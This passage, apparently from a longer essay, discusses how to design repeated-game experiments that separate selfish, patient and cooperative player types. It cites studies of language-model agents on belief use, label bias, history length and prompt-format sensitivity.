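The five types produce only three different records. Defection in Low is also ambiguous, because a patient player will defect there if they expect their partner to defect. In the original game, nearly all experienced players cooperated in the first round, but only about half cooperated in Low towards the end of a run. Many were reacting to a partner's defection, and pairs who cooperated successfully had already left Low, so the lower rate probably does not mean that players had become less patient.

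### Partners with a known strategy

A researcher can separate all five types by replacing the partner with a program and telling the player what it will do. Four decisions are enough, where C means cooperate and D means defect:

| Type of player | Low: partner always cooperates | Low: partner cooperates until a defection, then always defects | High: partner always cooperates | High: partner defects whenever in High, and has just done so |
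|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and short-sighted | D | D | D | D |
| Selfish and patient | C | C | D | D |
| Conditional cooperator | C | C | C | D |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C |
| Selfish and patient, but believes the state never changes | D | C | D | D |

The partner in the last column always cooperates in Low.

With a partner who always cooperates, a patient player who understands the rules cooperates once to reach High and then defects, for an average of 235. The mistaken player defects because this partner never punishes defection, and earns 125 per round in Low. With the trigger program, the mistaken player cooperates, since defecting would gain 25 once and lose 40 in every later round.

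Four choices can produce 16 patterns, and 11 of them fit none of the five types. Someone who values both players' payoffs equally would produce one of those 11 (C, C, D, C), because a lone defection in High raises the combined payoff. An unexpected pattern can therefore come from a type that the researcher left out, but it can also come from careless or random play.

The test works only if players believe what they are told about the partner. A simple check is to ask them to predict the partner's next move.

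### Control conditions

A condition without scarcity, like the abundant version of the energy-reserve study, can test whether players can operate the game. If they do well there, their failures under scarcity don't come from unreadable answers or misuse of the controls. But it can't test whether they can work out a limit, because they don't need one.

Having one player manage the resource alone is more informative, because this keeps the planning and arithmetic but removes the conflict of interest. The two-state game has a simple solo version:

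- In Low, the player can take 125 and stay there, or take 100 and move to High.
- In High, the player can take 190 and return to Low, or take 130 and stay.

With a discount factor of 0.75, alternating between the states is worth about 138.6 per round and staying in Low is worth 125, so a player who understands the rules and is patient enough will alternate. Generosity and distrust can't affect the result. In GovSim's skill tests, even the best models usually chose an unsustainable amount when deciding alone, so selfishness is probably not the main reason for the collapses in that game.

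A version of the game in which chance decides the next state is a useful control for foresight. Suppose the partner always cooperates. A selfish, patient player should cooperate in Low if that leads to High, but defect there if chance decides the next state. Unconditional cooperators cooperate under both rules. Short-sighted players defect under both, as do players who wrongly believe that the state never changes. Choosing differently under the two rules is therefore good evidence that a player looked ahead, but making the same choice under both has several possible explanations.

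Vespa and Wilson's 2019 experiment used this control, and they concluded that people readily take the transition rule into account. Their conclusion is about the average participant. To classify an individual, a researcher would have to test the same person under both rules, and experience with one might affect play under the other. With a language model, the researcher can start a fresh conversation for each rule.

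A known last round gives a simpler test. Suppose the game is in Low with two rounds left and the partner always cooperates. Cooperating now and defecting in the last round gives 100 + 280 = 380, while defecting twice gives 250. If the game is in Low with only one round left, defecting gives 125 and cooperating gives 100. A selfish player who looks one round ahead will cooperate with two rounds left and defect with one left. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate in both cases, and a short-sighted player would defect in both.

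A researcher can also vary the probability that the game continues. In Geng and colleagues' two-state game, where cooperating costs 1 and yields a benefit of 5 in one state and 2 in the other, unconditional cooperation is stable only if the discount factor is above one third. Cooperating only in the more productive state requires a discount factor above 0.2, which is the cost divided by the benefit in that state. A player who cooperates in both states whether the discount factor is 0.25 or 0.9 isn't responding to how long the game is likely to last. The player may be kind, or may have ignored the information about the game's length.

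### Knowing something and using it

The most direct check for misunderstanding is to ask comprehension questions, such as which state follows joint cooperation in Low. A wrong answer suggests misunderstanding, but a player who answers correctly may still not use this knowledge when choosing.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured this gap in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models repeatedly played two-action games with random payoffs against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs about this probability by asking them directly and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that reads information from a model's internal activity.

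The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between choosing at random and playing as well as possible, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all of the rest. The models would also have done better by acting on the beliefs they stated.

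The information was simple, since Sobotka and colleagues found that a similar tool could estimate the opponent's probabilities almost as well from the visible record of moves. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning, so the gap may be smaller when they can. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

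Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. The models often chose the best action with a probability above 90% when it was called A, but much less reliably when it was called B. This bias can distort a test of selfishness if one label always means defection. Huynh and colleagues called defection "Option A". They tested other models, which may not share the bias, but swapping the labels in half of the runs would have shown whether the label affected the models' choices.

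A model's apparent beliefs can also change during a game. By round ten, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, less than half as closely as at the start. The answer to a comprehension question asked before the first round may therefore be weak evidence of what the model understands in later rounds.

### How the game is described

A language model receives the game only as text, and different descriptions of the same game can lead to very different play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. The network was the same in every round, and the "state" in the title is the text about earlier rounds.

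Drivers can take one of two ordinary routes or a bridge that combines parts of both. Taking the bridge is much like defecting, because it is always at least as good for the individual, but if all 18 drivers take it, each loses 360 points, compared with 300 if they split evenly between the ordinary routes.

The researchers gave the drivers either a full chat transcript or a summary. The text showed everyone's choices or only the driver's own, and it reported either payoffs or regret, which is how much more the driver could have earned on the best route. The average number of drivers on the bridge was:

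| Information about earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, with payoffs | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Everyone's choices, with regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own choices, with payoffs | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Own choices, with regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the average was 14.82.

A researcher who tested GPT-4o in only one format might conclude that it puts the group first (top left) or that it is almost entirely selfish (bottom right). Confusion explains the low number in the bottom-right format better than selfishness does, because with the average traffic there, a driver who switched to the bridge would have saved about 85 points per round. When Goodyear and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning, they found drivers who followed the crowd or considered only the previous round.

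The amount of history a model can see also affects how much it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games with fixed payoffs for up to 500 rounds. Each model could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Some declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

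Providing no history also often reduced cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 36% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given no history, and in all of them when given one round of history. In both cases, it was told in its instructions that it would probably meet the same partner again.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the length or the content of the history was responsible by keeping 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replacing 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested became much more cooperative, so the content mattered. A conditional cooperator would respond in the same way, although the researchers treat this response as a weakness. Suppose a player refuses to cooperate while a partner's defection is still visible. If the partner defects once and then cooperates, this player will punish them for two rounds with a two-round history and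 for 80 rounds with an 80-round history. The player's cooperation rate therefore changes with the length of the history even though its disposition stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether short-sighted reasoning caused the decline. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of long-term reasoning in a public goods game, and it then cooperated more in all four games, even with 80 rounds visible. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

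Details that a test's author may not consider part of the game can affect how agents play. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) assigned models a character in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and changed only the format of the character's description. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Reframing the game in terms of morality or risk had less effect, at most 19 points. These comparisons assume that the formats describe the same character, which is partly a matter of judgement.

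The change of description often had a larger effect when a model played against a copy of itself. It moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points against a copy, compared with an average of 27 points against four simple programs. This is probably because when one agent starts to defect, the other responds, and cooperation breaks down. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek. Scripted partners therefore tend to give a steadier measurement as well as a clearer one.

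### Has anyone varied only the transition rule?

Vespa and Wilson tested people by keeping the payoff tables the same and changing only the transition rule. No published study seems to have done this with language models. Huynh and colleagues instead changed only the size of the payoffs in a repeated game.

The energy-reserve study varied the growth rate, which is one part of its transition rule. But the models' choices affected the reserve at every growth rate, so the results don't show whether having that influence changed the models' choices.

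In the difficult version of the experiment with people, the cooperation rate was 61% when choices determined the state and 38% when chance did. The missing experiment would need only about 70 independent choices under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Using only first-round choices in Low would keep the choices independent and avoid comparing players who have reached different states.

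The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several versions of the instructions. In the study by Ye and colleagues, changing the format affected GPT-5.2 more than three times as much as the transition rule affected people. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which changes are relevant to a claim. Here, the transition rule should matter and the format of the instructions shouldn't. If the rule had an effect in only one format, they would call the finding "implementation-sensitive", and it would be poor evidence of foresight.

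### Do matrix games have the same problem?

One reply to the objection is that matrix games have the same ambiguities, but they are harder to see. The evidence on presentation supports this. The road network, the prisoner's dilemmas above and the random games that revealed the preference for the letter A all had fixed payoffs. Models can therefore misread a game, ignore what they know or react to irrelevant wording even when the state does not change.

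Another way to check the reply is to have the five types play the Low table once. The three selfish types defect and the two cooperators cooperate. A single round doesn't distinguish the short-sighted player from the patient one, but it correctly classifies both as selfish.

If the Low table repeats indefinitely, the short-sighted player still defects, but the other four types can cooperate in every round with a copy of themselves. The reply is right about this game, because a high cooperation rate could reflect patience, reciprocity or unconditional kindness. The two-state game separates the types slightly better, with three different records instead of two, because patient, selfish players who don't rely on punishment defect in High.

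However, a changing state also makes new mistakes possible, because players can be wrong about the transition rule. In the Norwegian experiment, people mismanaged a fish stock that was entirely their own. A fishery experiment therefore needs a solo condition before its results can count as evidence of greed. A one-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't need one, because a person choosing alone from a fixed table would only have to pick the largest number.
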